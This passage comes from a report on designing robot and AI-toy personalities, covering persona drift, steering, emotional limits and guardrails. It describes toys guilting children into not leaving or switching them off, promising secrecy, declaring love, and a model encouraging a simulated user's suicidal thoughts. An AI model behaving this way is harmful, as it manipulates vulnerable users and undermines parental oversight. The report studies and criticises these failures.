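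Their robot, William, was a Furhat head like the one in Mishra's experiment. It had an optimistic personality that looked for the fun in every situation and an impatient one that overreacted to small annoyances. Each worker wrote one line after receiving a short account of the situation, up to five lines of the conversation so far and a description of the character. Other workers, with the same information, scored the lines from 0 to 5, and only lines with a high enough average went into the script. The approval rate was 98.2% for both optimistic lines and lines with no set personality, and 96.3% for impatient lines, so writing in character was hardly any more difficult.

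An expert designed William's facial expressions, and workers rated how well each one suited each situation. For example, a happy smile suits the optimist in general but may look wrong when the player has just lost. William then picked an expression at random, with better-rated ones more likely and a correction to avoid repetition. This makes the responses varied but keeps them in character.

Twenty-three employees played a trivia game about animated films with William over four days. On average, they had about 11 sessions of just under three minutes. William acquired new lines at the end of each day, and the small talk grew from about 6 turns per session on the first day to nearly 15 on the last. Yet the average in-character score of the lines a player heard changed little between sessions, by 0.05 points for the optimist and 0.08 for the impatient version. Players also found the two versions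 distinct, with a median agreeableness rating of 5.5 on a seven-point scale for the optimist and 2.5 for the impatient one. They mostly agreed that William's speech and expressions matched its personality, though they found the combination only somewhat natural.

The in-character scores come from workers who judged each line in advance, so they can differ from how the line sounded during the game. As Mota and colleagues point out, "You are a superstar!" may sound sarcastic to a player who has just scored only two points. They also chose two strong and opposite characters, and it is unclear whether strangers could write a subtle one equally well.

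### Persona prompts

A language model given a persona prompt improvises the robot's lines, so nobody has to write them. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight components that such a prompt should have and checks which of them ten published studies of robots with language models included. The table applies the components to an imaginary library robot.

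| Component | Example for a library robot | Included by |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | You are Pip, a dry-humoured guide. | 9 of 10 |
| Capability boundary | You have no arms and cannot leave this floor. | 0 of 10 |
| Transparency | Tell visitors that a language model writes your replies. | 0 of 10 |
| Task | Help visitors find books. | 6 of 10 |
| Expectation and failure protocol | If you don't know, say so and name the help desk. | 5 of 10 |
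| Privacy | Do not store visitors' names. | 2 of 10 |
| User adaptation | Use short sentences with children. | 3 of 10 |
| Ethical red lines | Never mock a visitor's reading ability. | 3 of 10 |

The missing capability boundaries are a problem for consistency of expression. A language model has no knowledge of the body it speaks for, so a helpful Pip may cheerfully offer to fetch a book from the top shelf. (The ten studies are a selection and not a systematic sample, so the counts say little about commercial products.)

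Ashok and colleagues also consulted 27 experts in human-robot interaction at a workshop in 2025. The experts worked in three groups that each filled in one questionnaire, so there are only three sets of answers. They doubted that users can reliably recognise a robot's personality. One group wrote that "subtle cues are often missed", and another that only extremes are clear. The Genoa and Disney results are compatible with this, since both teams tested extremes. Neither study showed that people can tell an extraversion of 0.3 from one of 0.5, so users may not notice such a difference even if a designer tunes it carefully.

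The experts regarded memory as the main obstacle to continuity over time. A prompt can describe a character, but if a robot forgets yesterday's quarrel, its behavior today cannot reflect it. They pointed to the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Storing more about the user raises privacy questions, which is one reason the prompt includes a line on privacy. The template still needs to be tested with users, which Ashok and colleagues leave to future work.

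### Drift

A persona prompt is text at the start of a conversation. It may be nearly all of the model's input at the first reply, but after an hour it is a few lines among thousands. *Drift* is the gradual movement away from the intended personality or limits during an interaction, and researchers have measured it many times in language models.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. They cut the conversations off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each. As the conversations grew longer, the models' responses showed less knowledge of the characters' backgrounds, sounded less like the characters and mentioned being AI more often. The models' Big Five scores moved from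 those of the character towards those of the same model with no persona. By the end, an automatic search found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the characters from the model with no persona.

The conversations were still well within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to the prompt. The researchers suggest that the prompt has less influence as the dialogue grows, until the model reverts to the habits it acquired in training. Larger models also drifted, but less.

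Characters also faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they asked the character about itself. For example, if the maker of the haughty second version of Poketomo relied on a prompt alone, the haughtiness would probably fade soonest in the homes that used the robot most for everyday jobs. Drift also had a benefit, because the characters at first answered more harmful questions than the plain models did and refused more of them as they faded.

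Emotional conversations can pull a model away from its default character, the helpful Assistant that companies train it to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of three models while the models played 275 roles and while they answered normally, as the Assistant. Subtracting the average activations for the roles from the average for the Assistant gives a direction called the Assistant Axis. The further a model's activations lie along it, the more the model behaves like the Assistant.

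The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when users asked for help with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, which explained between 53% and 77% of the variation. The model therefore seems to shift with each message rather than change gradually, which suggests that changing the subject could bring it back. A companion robot may show both kinds of drift, sometimes in one afternoon, becoming bland when its owner asks about pasta and strange when the owner confides in it.

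Models vary widely in how much they drift. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), researchers found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *ContextEcho* (2026) compares 23 newer models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Knowing which organisation made a model did not help predict which of these it would do. Compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to save space, did not reliably restore the original persona. A home robot that summarises each day's conversation could likewise carry the drifted tone into the next day.

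The choice of measure affects what counts as drift. *SPASM* (2026) uses a simple one. At set points in a conversation, the researchers ask a simulated person the same questions, for example what motivates them at this stage of life. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes its distance from the first answer:

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_0)

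A value of 0 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. But the measure counts every change of meaning, including justified ones. If a robot learns that its owner is ill and now names the illness as its main concern, it scores as drifting even though its character may not have changed. It would be better to ask a robot questions whose answers ought to stay the same.

All of these measurements come from text conversations, not robots. A robot could drift more slowly if its software starts a new conversation each time someone walks up to it. But a robot also has a library of facial expressions that stays the same, so when its language drifts out of character, its words can stop matching its face.

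### Memory, fine-tuning and steering

Memory helps most with consistency over days. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Character Generation and Adaptive Human-Robot Interaction with Personality Shaping*, gave a simulated kitchen robot a Big Five profile and a store of recent events, which a language model condenses into lasting preferences at the end of each day. In one scene, a student called Ella comes home delighted that her professor has "curved" her exam. The robot dances when it has the exam in its memory, but without memory it interprets the remark as a story about social rejection and consoles her. One of the researchers played Ella, so the scene illustrates the mechanism but does not measure its benefit.

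But memory preserves whatever the software stores in it, including lapses like the AI Panda's. A safer design would store facts about the user and reload the character from its original description. Similarly, Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest retrieving only the parts of the conversation relevant to the current question and supplying them alongside the persona description.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the character no longer depends on a few lines of text. The results on drift give some reason to expect this to work. When characters set by a prompt fade, models revert to the persona they acquired in training, and if the maker had trained the haughtiness in, it would be part of that persona. However, the Assistant persona also comes from such training, and Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models to it only loosely. Three of the ten robot studies reviewed by Ashok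 and colleagues used fine-tuned models for turn-taking, understanding children and conversations over several sessions, but none of the three used them to test whether a character lasts.

*Activation steering* intervenes while the model is running, by adding a direction to its activations. Lu and colleagues use a conditional version called activation capping:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer of the model, v is the Assistant Axis (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, nothing changes at position 7 because the minimum is 0. At position 3 the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the model to 5. This limits character in the way a cap on valence limits emotion. The researchers applied the formula to 8 of the 64 layers in one model and 16 of the 80 in another. Harmful responses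 to prompts that exploit role-play fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

A limit calibrated on the Assistant might suppress a Poketomo's intended haughtiness along with its dangerous replies, because traits such as "dramatic" and "subversive" lie far from the Assistant end of the axis. A maker could instead compute an axis for the robot's intended character by comparing the model's activations in and out of that role. That axis would need its own tests, because Lu and colleagues aimed to stabilise only the Assistant. The maker would also need access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually lack.

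Methods for steering individual traits are less mature. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) summarises the recent work. Frising and Balcells found that directions for the Big Five detect a trait well but are weaker at changing it, and Bhandari and colleagues found that these directions depend on one another. Pushing a model towards agreeableness may therefore shift other traits too, much as the rude Kinova arm also seemed unstable. For now, these directions may be more useful for warning an operator when a robot's personality is drifting. These experiments, like those on capping, used language models without bodies.

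### Whether a personality can adapt and stay consistent

Many designers want a robot to adapt to its owner. A sceptic may object that such a robot has no personality to keep consistent, because its character only reflects the people it has lived with. A year with a gruff owner, for example, would make it gruff.

The usual reply is that the rules of change can stay fixed while the behaviour changes. In the Genoa architecture, the trait weights and comfort thresholds stay the same while the robot learns which actions work. A disagreeable robot may ask a happy person a provocative question that it predicts will cause anger. If the person keeps smiling, the software lowers the expected reward for that action and chooses it less often in that situation. The part of the reward for how appropriate an action is in its context never changes. After a month, two disagreeable robots in different homes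 might tease their owners in different ways, but both would still tease them. The simulated kitchen robot similarly learns whether Ella prefers jokes or tea, while its Big Five settings stay the same.

A fixed rule is not enough, because "copy the owner" is also a fixed rule and it produces the robot the sceptic describes. The rule also has to limit how far the personality can move, and preferably how fast. Suppose a robot starts with an extraversion of 0.4 on the Genoa scale and its owner prefers −0.5. Each day the software closes 5% of the remaining gap, but it may never move extraversion more than 0.2 from the starting value. Extraversion falls by 0.045 on the first day, reaches 0.2 on the fifth and stays there. The robot has become quieter but is still an extravert, whereas without the limit it would end up with the owner's preferred value.

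Li and colleagues provide the best evidence from a physical robot. Before the planning task, the robot Ameca interviewed each person for four and a half minutes, asking, for example, which behaviour they could not tolerate from a teammate. A language model turned the answers into a profile of traits, values and if-then rules, and the software compiled the profile into a persona prompt. An example profile, of Albert Einstein, includes the rule that if a question seems technically complicated but conceptually confused, the robot should look for the simplest underlying principle. People rated the consistency of the tailored robot's persona at 4.32 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 for the generic robot's.

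Adapting a robot to its user need not make it seem inconsistent. But Ameca adapted before a ten-minute task and kept the same persona throughout, which is much easier than changing gradually over months. The generic version's ill-timed facial expressions probably also widened the gap between it and the adapted version. The profile modelled the user's own personality, and people do not always want a companion like themselves.

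Whether a robot's changing personality seems consistent depends on who knows the rule behind the changes. The 2012 Furby's personality changed according to a fixed script, so Hasbro's engineers could regard its design as consistent, but owners who could not see the script had to guess the rule.

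## Which strong emotions and opinions designers rule out, and why

A robot with a consistent character can still beg its owner every evening to stay, so designers also have to decide what the character must never do. The hardest decisions concern strong emotions and opinions, because both can change how people behave.

### Strength, kind and occasion

A designer can limit how strong an emotion gets, which emotions the robot shows at all, or when it shows them.

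The caps on valence and arousal described earlier limit how strongly a robot expresses emotion. They suit displays that do harm by being loud or sudden, such as an angry face that frightens a toddler, but they do little to prevent harm from words. A robot can say quietly that it will be lonely tonight, with hardly any arousal, and that may keep a child in the room longer than a wail would.

Designers can rule out an emotion altogether. Rage is an obvious candidate because it looks like a threat, especially in a robot with arms. Jealousy implies that the user's other friendships hurt the robot. A declaration of love implies a commitment that the maker can end by shutting down a server, as Jibo's owners found out. Guilt-inducing sadness makes the user responsible for unhappiness that they can relieve only by doing what the robot wants. Leaving these emotions off the list of expressions a language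 model can choose from keeps them off the robot's face, but the model can still write a jealous remark.

Designers sometimes allow an emotion but forbid it at certain moments, especially when a user wants to leave or is in distress. The robot then has to recognise those moments. A user's wish to leave is easy to detect when they say "I have to go now", but harder when a four-year-old just wanders off towards the kitchen.

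Suppose parents complain that a robot looks heartbroken every bedtime. The maker can fix this with a rule that the robot always answers a goodbye with a friendly goodbye, which leaves the rest of its character unchanged. Lowering the cap on sadness would only make the robot look less heartbroken at bedtime, and removing sadness entirely would also stop it from looking sad when the child's hamster dies.

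### The argument for limits

The usual argument for such limits is that people respond socially to a robot's emotional displays, that these responses can change their decisions, and that the robot's maker gains from some of those changes. If so, makers have both the means and a motive to influence what users decide.

People respond socially, though not always warmly. In a University of Cambridge study published in March 2026, researchers watched young children play with Gabbo, a cuddly toy with a chatbot inside. One girl told Gabbo that she loved it and a boy called it his friend, according to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children who tried AI toys at the University of Washington and were curious at first, but also reacted with frustration and antipathy.

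Many of these toys work badly, so some frustration is unsurprising. *AI Toys*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology, describes toys that froze in mid-sentence, repeated the same response and reacted to conversations not meant for them. These faults probably give children some protection from attachment, and better engineering will remove them. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's toy research, told Ars Technica that failing guardrails can be fixed. She also sees problems when "the tech gets too good" and a toy offers to be a child's best friend.

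Research on chatbots supports the premise about decisions, as do the experiments on switching off robots described below. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 working paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot replied with a tactic such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye up to 14-fold. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

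That is good evidence that a few words at the right moment can make people stay longer. But the participants were adults typing to software without a body, and a child with a plush toy may react more strongly or not at all. Emotional displays can also change behaviour for the better, as they did in Mishra's picture-sorting game.

The premise about makers' gains depends on how they charge. Common Sense Media found toys that present themselves as constant companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month. A child who uses such a toy for an hour and a half a day reaches the limit on day 20, and the parents then have to choose between paying and an upset child. Some toys also use virtual coins and gems to encourage purchases. Mike Rizkalla, whose company makes an offline companion called Snorble, said at a public discussion at MIT that the incentives of investors, builders and families are "misaligned",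 as TechRadar's *‘This use of the first person in chatbots has got to go’* reports. (He sells an alternative to chatbot toys, so he has an interest in saying this.)

A maker that charges once but pays a model provider for every reply has the opposite incentive, because longer conversations cost it more. Clinginess can also backfire on makers that do profit from longer use. In De Freitas's last experiment, the tactics that kept people chatting also made them more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. But a robot can be clingy without anyone intending it. Language models learn from a lot of writing in which people plead with each other to stay, and a persona prompt that asks for a "best friend" may be enough to make a model do the same.

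Even if all three premises hold, the argument is incomplete, because a human friend's sadness also changes our decisions, and we rarely call it manipulation when she asks us to stay because she is having a terrible week. We learn something true from her sadness, and we would want to know it. We can learn something true from a robot's display too. If it looks afraid when a child carries it down the stairs, a fall really could break it. But when a robot looks crushed because its owner is going to bed, the owner learns no comparable fact unless the software can suffer, and nothing about these toys gives much reason to think it can.

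Designers can therefore reasonably judge a display by whether it tells users something true that matters to them or only pushes them towards an outcome. Jealousy fails this test, as does sadness when a user says goodbye. Mild annoyance at being poked in the eye passes if poking can damage the screen. The argument most strongly supports limiting when a robot shows emotion and banning a few kinds of emotion. It gives less support to capping the intensity of all emotions, and the better reason for that cap is that intense displays can frighten people.

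### What the toy tests found

PIRG and Common Sense Media each tested AI toys twice between November 2025 and November 2026.

| Test | Toys | Findings on emotion |
|---|---|---|
| PIRG, November 2025 | 4 | Two sometimes discouraged testers from leaving |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | 3 | Toys posed as friends, with no guardrails against dependency |
| PIRG, November 2026 | 7 | Miko was no longer clingy, but testers could still get some toys to be |
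| Common Sense Media, November 2026 | 5 | All five claimed to love the user |

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that some AI toys acted dismayed when testers said they had to go. One was the Miko 3 robot, which would suggest doing something else when a tester tried to turn it off, Cross recalled in the Ars Technica article. Curio's Grok, a talking toy rocket, gave a similar answer to "I want to leave." Cross objected that "You shouldn't have a toy guilting a child into not turning it off." PIRG went further and recommended that companies neither design nor market AI toys as emotional companions for children, The National (2025) reports.

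A year later, Cross told KERO that Miko no longer tried to keep users from leaving. So at least one maker removed the behaviour within a year of the criticism, without giving up the rest of the product.

The worst failures in PIRG's 2026 test of seven toys involved what the toys talked about. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs Panda both gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous household items, Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports. The Bunny's limits began to weaken after about 20 minutes, sooner than the Panda's. Alilo had promised a detailed review after the Bunny failed in 2025, but PIRG judged whatever it changed insufficient.

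FoloToy's Kumma bear did much better. FoloToy had suspended sales after PIRG's 2025 test, and by 2026 the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. A single toy could also do better on some topics than on others. *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (ConsumerAffairs, 2026) reports that the Ebloma ILY Yeti mostly avoided mature content but suggested where to find potentially dangerous objects.

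Common Sense Media's November test focused more on relationships. According to Jolyen (2026), in *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years*, researchers gave Grem, Lovi, Meemo Bear, BubblePal Panda and Tavlshero's AI Puppy more than 600 prompts. Some toys declared love and suggested that they were more entertaining than real friends or school activities, and the toys sometimes promised to keep secrets. Promising secrecy is worse than clinginess because it may discourage a child from telling a parent what else the toy does.

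Most of the five refused direct requests for sexual or violent content, although one took part in a detailed violent role-play. Their makers had evidently tried to restrict dangerous topics. All five declared love, which suggests that the makers had not tried to prevent it or saw it as a selling point. Common Sense Media had found the same gap in January. The toys had guardrails on sensitive topics but none on attachment, and 27% of their outputs were still unsuitable for children.

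These tests can show that a behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often children encounter it. The testers were adults looking for failures, and some of the worst answers took a lot of persistence to elicit. None of the children in the Cambridge study met a toy that tried to stop them from leaving, and Gabbo never said "I love you" back. The tests do not measure how hearing such a declaration every day affects a child, and a year of toy tests is too short to find out.

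### The case for letting a robot look unhappy

Gabbo shows the problem with removing every negative emotion, as a designer might decide to do after reading these results. *More Tech, Less Play*, a Common Dreams opinion piece against AI toys, reports that a three-year-old called Joshua repeatedly asked Gabbo whether it was sad. It eventually replied that it was feeling great. When Joshua said that he was sad himself, it told him not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and proposed to keep the fun going.

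That reply closed a conversation that Joshua had tried several times to open, even though it contained no negative emotion and nobody would call it clingy or frightening. Gabbo needed to acknowledge his sadness and, ideally, suggest telling a grown-up, but it did not need to show sadness itself. The limit for moments of distress should therefore forbid displays that turn attention to the robot's own troubles and still permit a concerned face. The agreeable version of Navel, which answered fear with sadness, would stay within this limit if it kept the conversation on the person.

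Toys respond to distress inconsistently. When Common Sense Media's testers said they were hurt, scared or in danger, some toys might suggest a trusted adult, others treated it as a game, and others refused to respond.

Negative emotion can also mark a boundary. Common Sense Media complains that AI toys never have bad days and never say "not now, I'm busy". It argues that children learn to compromise from siblings who don't always share and parents who sometimes lose patience, so an always agreeable companion may make real people seem difficult by comparison. That is plausible for a child who spends hours a day with the toy, but Common Sense Media bases this on what psychologists know about child development and did not follow any children to see whether it happens.

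A robot that is occasionally grumpy would provide some of this friction. It would also be more lifelike, which may make it easier to get attached to. Common Dreams argues similarly that more empathic toys would be more compelling and therefore more harmful. This is a decent reason to limit how long young children use the toy instead of trying to perfect its moods. But an adult who found the first Poketomo's constant validation tiresome can reasonably choose the haughty one.

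Displays of anger or hurt may also discourage abuse, as the first section described. In teaching, negative displays can be essential. A robot patient that stays cheerful while describing chest pain gives medical students a false idea of how patients behave. Therapists may want a robot that shows fear so that a child can practise recognising it. In these settings an operator chooses the emotion for a purpose and can stop the exercise, which removes most concern about hidden commercial motives.

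The last reason is believability. If a character gives the same smile in response to an insult and a present, people will soon stop treating the smile as meaningful. Believability justifies some negative emotion, but it hardly requires the most intense kinds. A robot can be recognisably grumpy without showing rage, and can look pleased to see someone without declaring love.

Love is the hardest of these to handle, because the child often says it first. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells* quotes this as one of the tonally inappropriate replies in the Cambridge study. A limit evidently kept the toy from declaring love, but nobody seems to have designed what it should say instead. It would have been better for Gabbo to thank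 the child, say that it is a toy and offer to carry on with the game.

Sherry Turkle would go further and stop chatbots from using the first person. TechRadar quotes her as saying that anyone who wants "a nonexistent thing" to tell a child "I love you, I'm your person" needs a strong case. Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre, who carried out the Cambridge study, have a less drastic aim, which Goodacre calls "relational integrity", the toy's responsibility to convey that it is a computer, is not alive and has no feelings.

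Neither rule fits easily with pretend play. When one child in the Cambridge study told Gabbo that it was time to go to sleep, the toy replied that it did not sleep, which was accurate but ruined the game. Children have put dolls to bed for centuries, and nobody considers it deception. A toy can likewise close its eyes and snore when a child says it is sleepy, because the claim comes from the child. But if the toy announces without prompting that it will miss the child all night, it introduces a claim about its own feelings that the child may take literally. This is more likely with children of five and under, who Common Sense Media holds cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people.

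### Facts, tastes, morals and politics

Designers need to distinguish more finely among opinions than among emotions, because a robot that never said anything contestable could say very little. "Jazz began in New Orleans" is a statement of fact, "I like jazz" is a preference of the character, "It's wrong to make fun of him for liking jazz" is a moral judgement, and "The city should pay for a jazz festival" is a political view.

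Few people object to robots stating facts if the facts are right. Common Sense Media's testers got wrong answers about science and history in the same confident tone as correct ones.

A preference such as "I like jazz" is fictional but mostly harmless, and it helps give the robot a character. The designer still has to watch for preferences that benefit somebody. "I like jazz" becomes an advertisement if the robot names a streaming service. If a toy says it prefers playing at home to going to school, that preference has consequences for the child, which is why the comparisons with friends and school in the November test are troubling.

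Moral judgements are harder to exclude than they seem, because a ban on all of them would also stop a robot from telling a child that hitting his sister is wrong. When Common Sense Media's testers explicitly presented harmful stereotypes to AI toys, the replies often began with "That's not true" and "Let's be kind to everyone". These are moral positions that very few parents would want to remove.

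Political views get the most attention, and they can easily pass for facts. Miiloo, a talking toy from a Chinese manufacturer, told testers that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China and called this "an established fact", The Week reports. The toy lowered its voice as it said this. China's government holds this position, but many people in Taiwan reject it. A guardrail that blocks only opinions would not have caught the answer, because it was worded as a fact. Someone has to decide which claims count as contested, and political pressure can influence that decision.

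### How much a robot's opinion can move people

Robots can influence moral judgement without stating a moral view. In *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams studied clarifying questions, which are common in robot dialogue. Suppose someone tells a robot to smash a colleague's laptop, and there are two on the desk. If the robot's software resolves ambiguity before checking whether a command is ethical, the robot will ask "Do you mean the black one or the silver one?" It might well refuse once it knew the answer, but asking the question implies that it would obey.

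Jackson and Williams found that when a robot asked people to clarify a command it would refuse, they got the wrong idea of what it was willing to do. They also judged the norm against the action to be weaker in that situation, though this does not show that a robot can change somebody's general principles. No designer would have classified the robot's question as an opinion, yet it still had this effect. To avoid it, the robot should check whether it would carry out any version of the command before asking which one the person means.

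Research on deliberate persuasion has mostly used language models in text conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues describe the largest experiments so far, which involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual made less difference. The successful methods worked largely by putting more information into the conversation, but they also made that information less accurate.

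A toy maker with no access to the model's training could make a robot noticeably more persuasive by adding a few sentences to its prompt. The finding about accuracy also matters for the distinction between facts and opinions, because a robot that tries to persuade may never say "I think" and can instead recite statistics, some of them wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much personal information adds to a model's persuasiveness. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, also from 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates with a clear winner. Without them, it did about as well as a human. Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller benefit from personalisation in a much larger sample, so their estimate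 deserves more weight. But a home robot with a year of memories has far more information about its owner than the models in either study had about participants.

Neither study used a robot, and both tested models that were trying to persuade people. A companion robot that mentions a political view once will have a smaller effect, if any. One that repeats the view over months to an owner who is fond of the robot might have a larger effect. The evidence justifies a rule against robots campaigning, but it is much weaker support for a rule against their ever expressing a view.

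### One question, three policies

If a ten-year-old asks the family's robot whether it is wrong to eat meat, the designer could have the robot decline to answer, present several views, or give an opinion and say whose it is.

| Policy | Possible answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "I don't talk about that. You could ask your dad." | The child also loses the facts |
| Balance | "Some people say yes, because animals suffer. Others say no, if the animals live well. What do you think?" | The designer still selects the arguments |
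| Disclosed opinion | "The company that made me thinks it's fine. Lots of people disagree." | One company's view reaches every home with the robot |

Declining to discuss a topic is the easiest policy to test, because a tester only has to check whether the robot declined. It also leaves the question to the family, as many parents would want. But a robot that declines to discuss meat and talks happily about zoos shows what its maker considers controversial. A robot that declines often also becomes dull, and may sound like Gabbo reciting its guidelines.

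Presenting both sides gives the child something to think about. It works badly when one side has a much stronger case, and it would be absurd if the child asked whether it is wrong to hit his sister. The order and length of the arguments can also favour one side. On eating meat, for example, a model may give three vivid details about slaughterhouses and only a vague phrase about tradition.

When a robot discloses that a statement is an opinion, listeners can give it less weight if they understand the disclosure, as an adult can but a five-year-old probably can't. If the robot's maker has never taken a position, it is also unclear whose opinion the robot is disclosing. The language model will produce a view when asked, but a different role or speaking style in the prompt might produce another, in which case "I think" would describe an accident of wording. This is a good reason to reserve first-person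 opinions for tastes, where little depends on the answer.

A mixture seems best for most homes. The robot can plainly state the few moral rules that almost every family shares, give adults and older children balanced answers on disputed questions, and refer younger children to their parents. Parents disagree about which questions are disputed, so they should be able to change this setting too. Mimi Ito, who directs the Connected Learning Lab at the University of California, Irvine, argued at the MIT event that families should decide their own norms for technology. She also called age-based rules "problematic", and it would indeed be crude for the robot to switch from deferring to discussing on a child's tenth birthday.

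### Values without opinions

A critic could reply that all this care is wasted, because a robot without opinions still conveys values through the subjects it avoids, the people it obeys and the behaviour it praises. No one had given Gabbo an opinion about sadness, but its cheerfulness suggested to Joshua that sadness is not a subject for conversation, as Common Dreams points out.

The critic is right that complete neutrality is impossible. Robots also have a difficulty that text chatbots lack, because their faces and voices can convey opinions. A robot can give a balanced answer about two candidates while smiling at one name and frowning at the other, and a filter that checks only the words would miss this. Similarly, Miiloo lowered its voice when it spoke about Taiwan, which made the remark sound more serious than a transcript would show.

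Some ways of conveying values are more acceptable than others. A robot that encourages children to share its toys and one that tells them how their parents should vote both influence people, but most families would accept only the first, whose influence they can see and object to. A designer who gives up on neutrality can still pursue the narrower goal of a robot that doesn't try to sway people on questions that divide the families who use it.

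Testers could check whether a robot favors one side by asking it matched questions about opposing parties, policies or religions, swapping the names, and comparing the length of its answers, its tone of voice and the valence of its expression. If its smile intensity averaged 40 for one party and 10 for the other, the robot would fail even if every sentence was balanced.

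## Enforcing limits while the robot is talking

A rule like the friendly goodbye has to work in a child's bedroom, where the maker can't see what happens and the child may say "I'm sleepy" instead of "goodbye". If a language model writes the toy's replies, the maker can enforce the rule in the model's training, in the prompt, as the model chooses each word, in the finished reply or over the whole conversation.

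### Where a limit can act

Training changes the model itself. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two replies, and training makes replies like it more likely. The maker could have people compare thousands of answers to goodbyes. The rule would then add no delay to a conversation, but training only makes breaking it less likely. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that training examples cover a tiny part of the conversations people can have, so an unusual goodbye may still get a pleading answer. Training can also make a model so cautious that it refuses harmless requests.

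A rule in the persona prompt takes a minute to write or change. It doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, though newer models can follow such rules well. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark in which language models act as a household robot, the prompt contains the house rules. The researchers reversed the relevant rules in 11 episodes to see whether the models were following them or just doing what is customary. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed with the original rules, it also passed with the reversed ones. That is a strong result for household tasks, but it doesn't show whether a model would still follow a rule about tone after an hour of chat.

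Software can also intervene while the model generates a reply. A model produces text piece by piece, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software can rule out a piece by setting its probability to zero. This can guarantee the form of a reply. If the software allows only 20 approved sentences after a goodbye, the toy will say one of them, provided it recognises the goodbye. Meaning is much harder to restrict this way. If the maker bans the word "lonely", the model can still write "It gets so quiet when you leave". Gentler methods, like the activation capping described earlier, make a quality more or less likely without forbidding particular words, but some distort the meaning or style of a reply.

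A filter on finished output checks each reply before the robot speaks it. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, for example, sort text into categories such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual content. The maker can be sure that the toy won't say anything the filter flags, but the filter may miss replies it should flag. If it judges each reply separately, a user can't weaken it by persisting, so a filter for sexual content would probably have stopped many of the AI Panda's worst answers. It would not have stopped clinginess, because the usual categories don't include pleading with a child to stay. It also can't detect a problem that builds up over ten replies that are each acceptable.

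To enforce limits while the robot is talking, the maker needs a supervisor, a program that tracks the conversation and can change or withhold the robot's next action. The supervisor can act on patterns in the conversation and keep the robot silent, but it can only act on what it measures.

Makers can stack these layers. If a filter and a supervisor each miss one bad reply in ten, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. But if neither can detect sarcasm, the second layer won't catch the sarcastic replies that the first one missed.

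### An allowed region for conversation

Ramnauth and colleagues propose limiting a robot's conversation the way engineers limit a robot arm's movements. An engineer who puts an arm in a kitchen marks out a region around the stove that the arm may not enter, and a separate program checks each movement before the motors carry it out. The engineer therefore doesn't have to trust the arm's learned movements to avoid the stove.

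They describe an interaction by its *state*, which is everything that affects what can happen next, including the conversation so far, the person's mood and who else is in the room. An *action* is whatever the robot does next, even if it only stays silent. Some states are acceptable and others are not. An action is allowed if it leads to an acceptable state however the person responds. If the conversation starts in an acceptable state and the robot takes only allowed actions, it can never reach an unacceptable one. In symbols, the set of allowed actions in state s is

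A_safe(s) = {a : f(s, a, ξ) is in S_safe for every ξ}

Here a is an action, S_safe is the set of acceptable states, ξ is everything the robot does not control, and f gives the next state.

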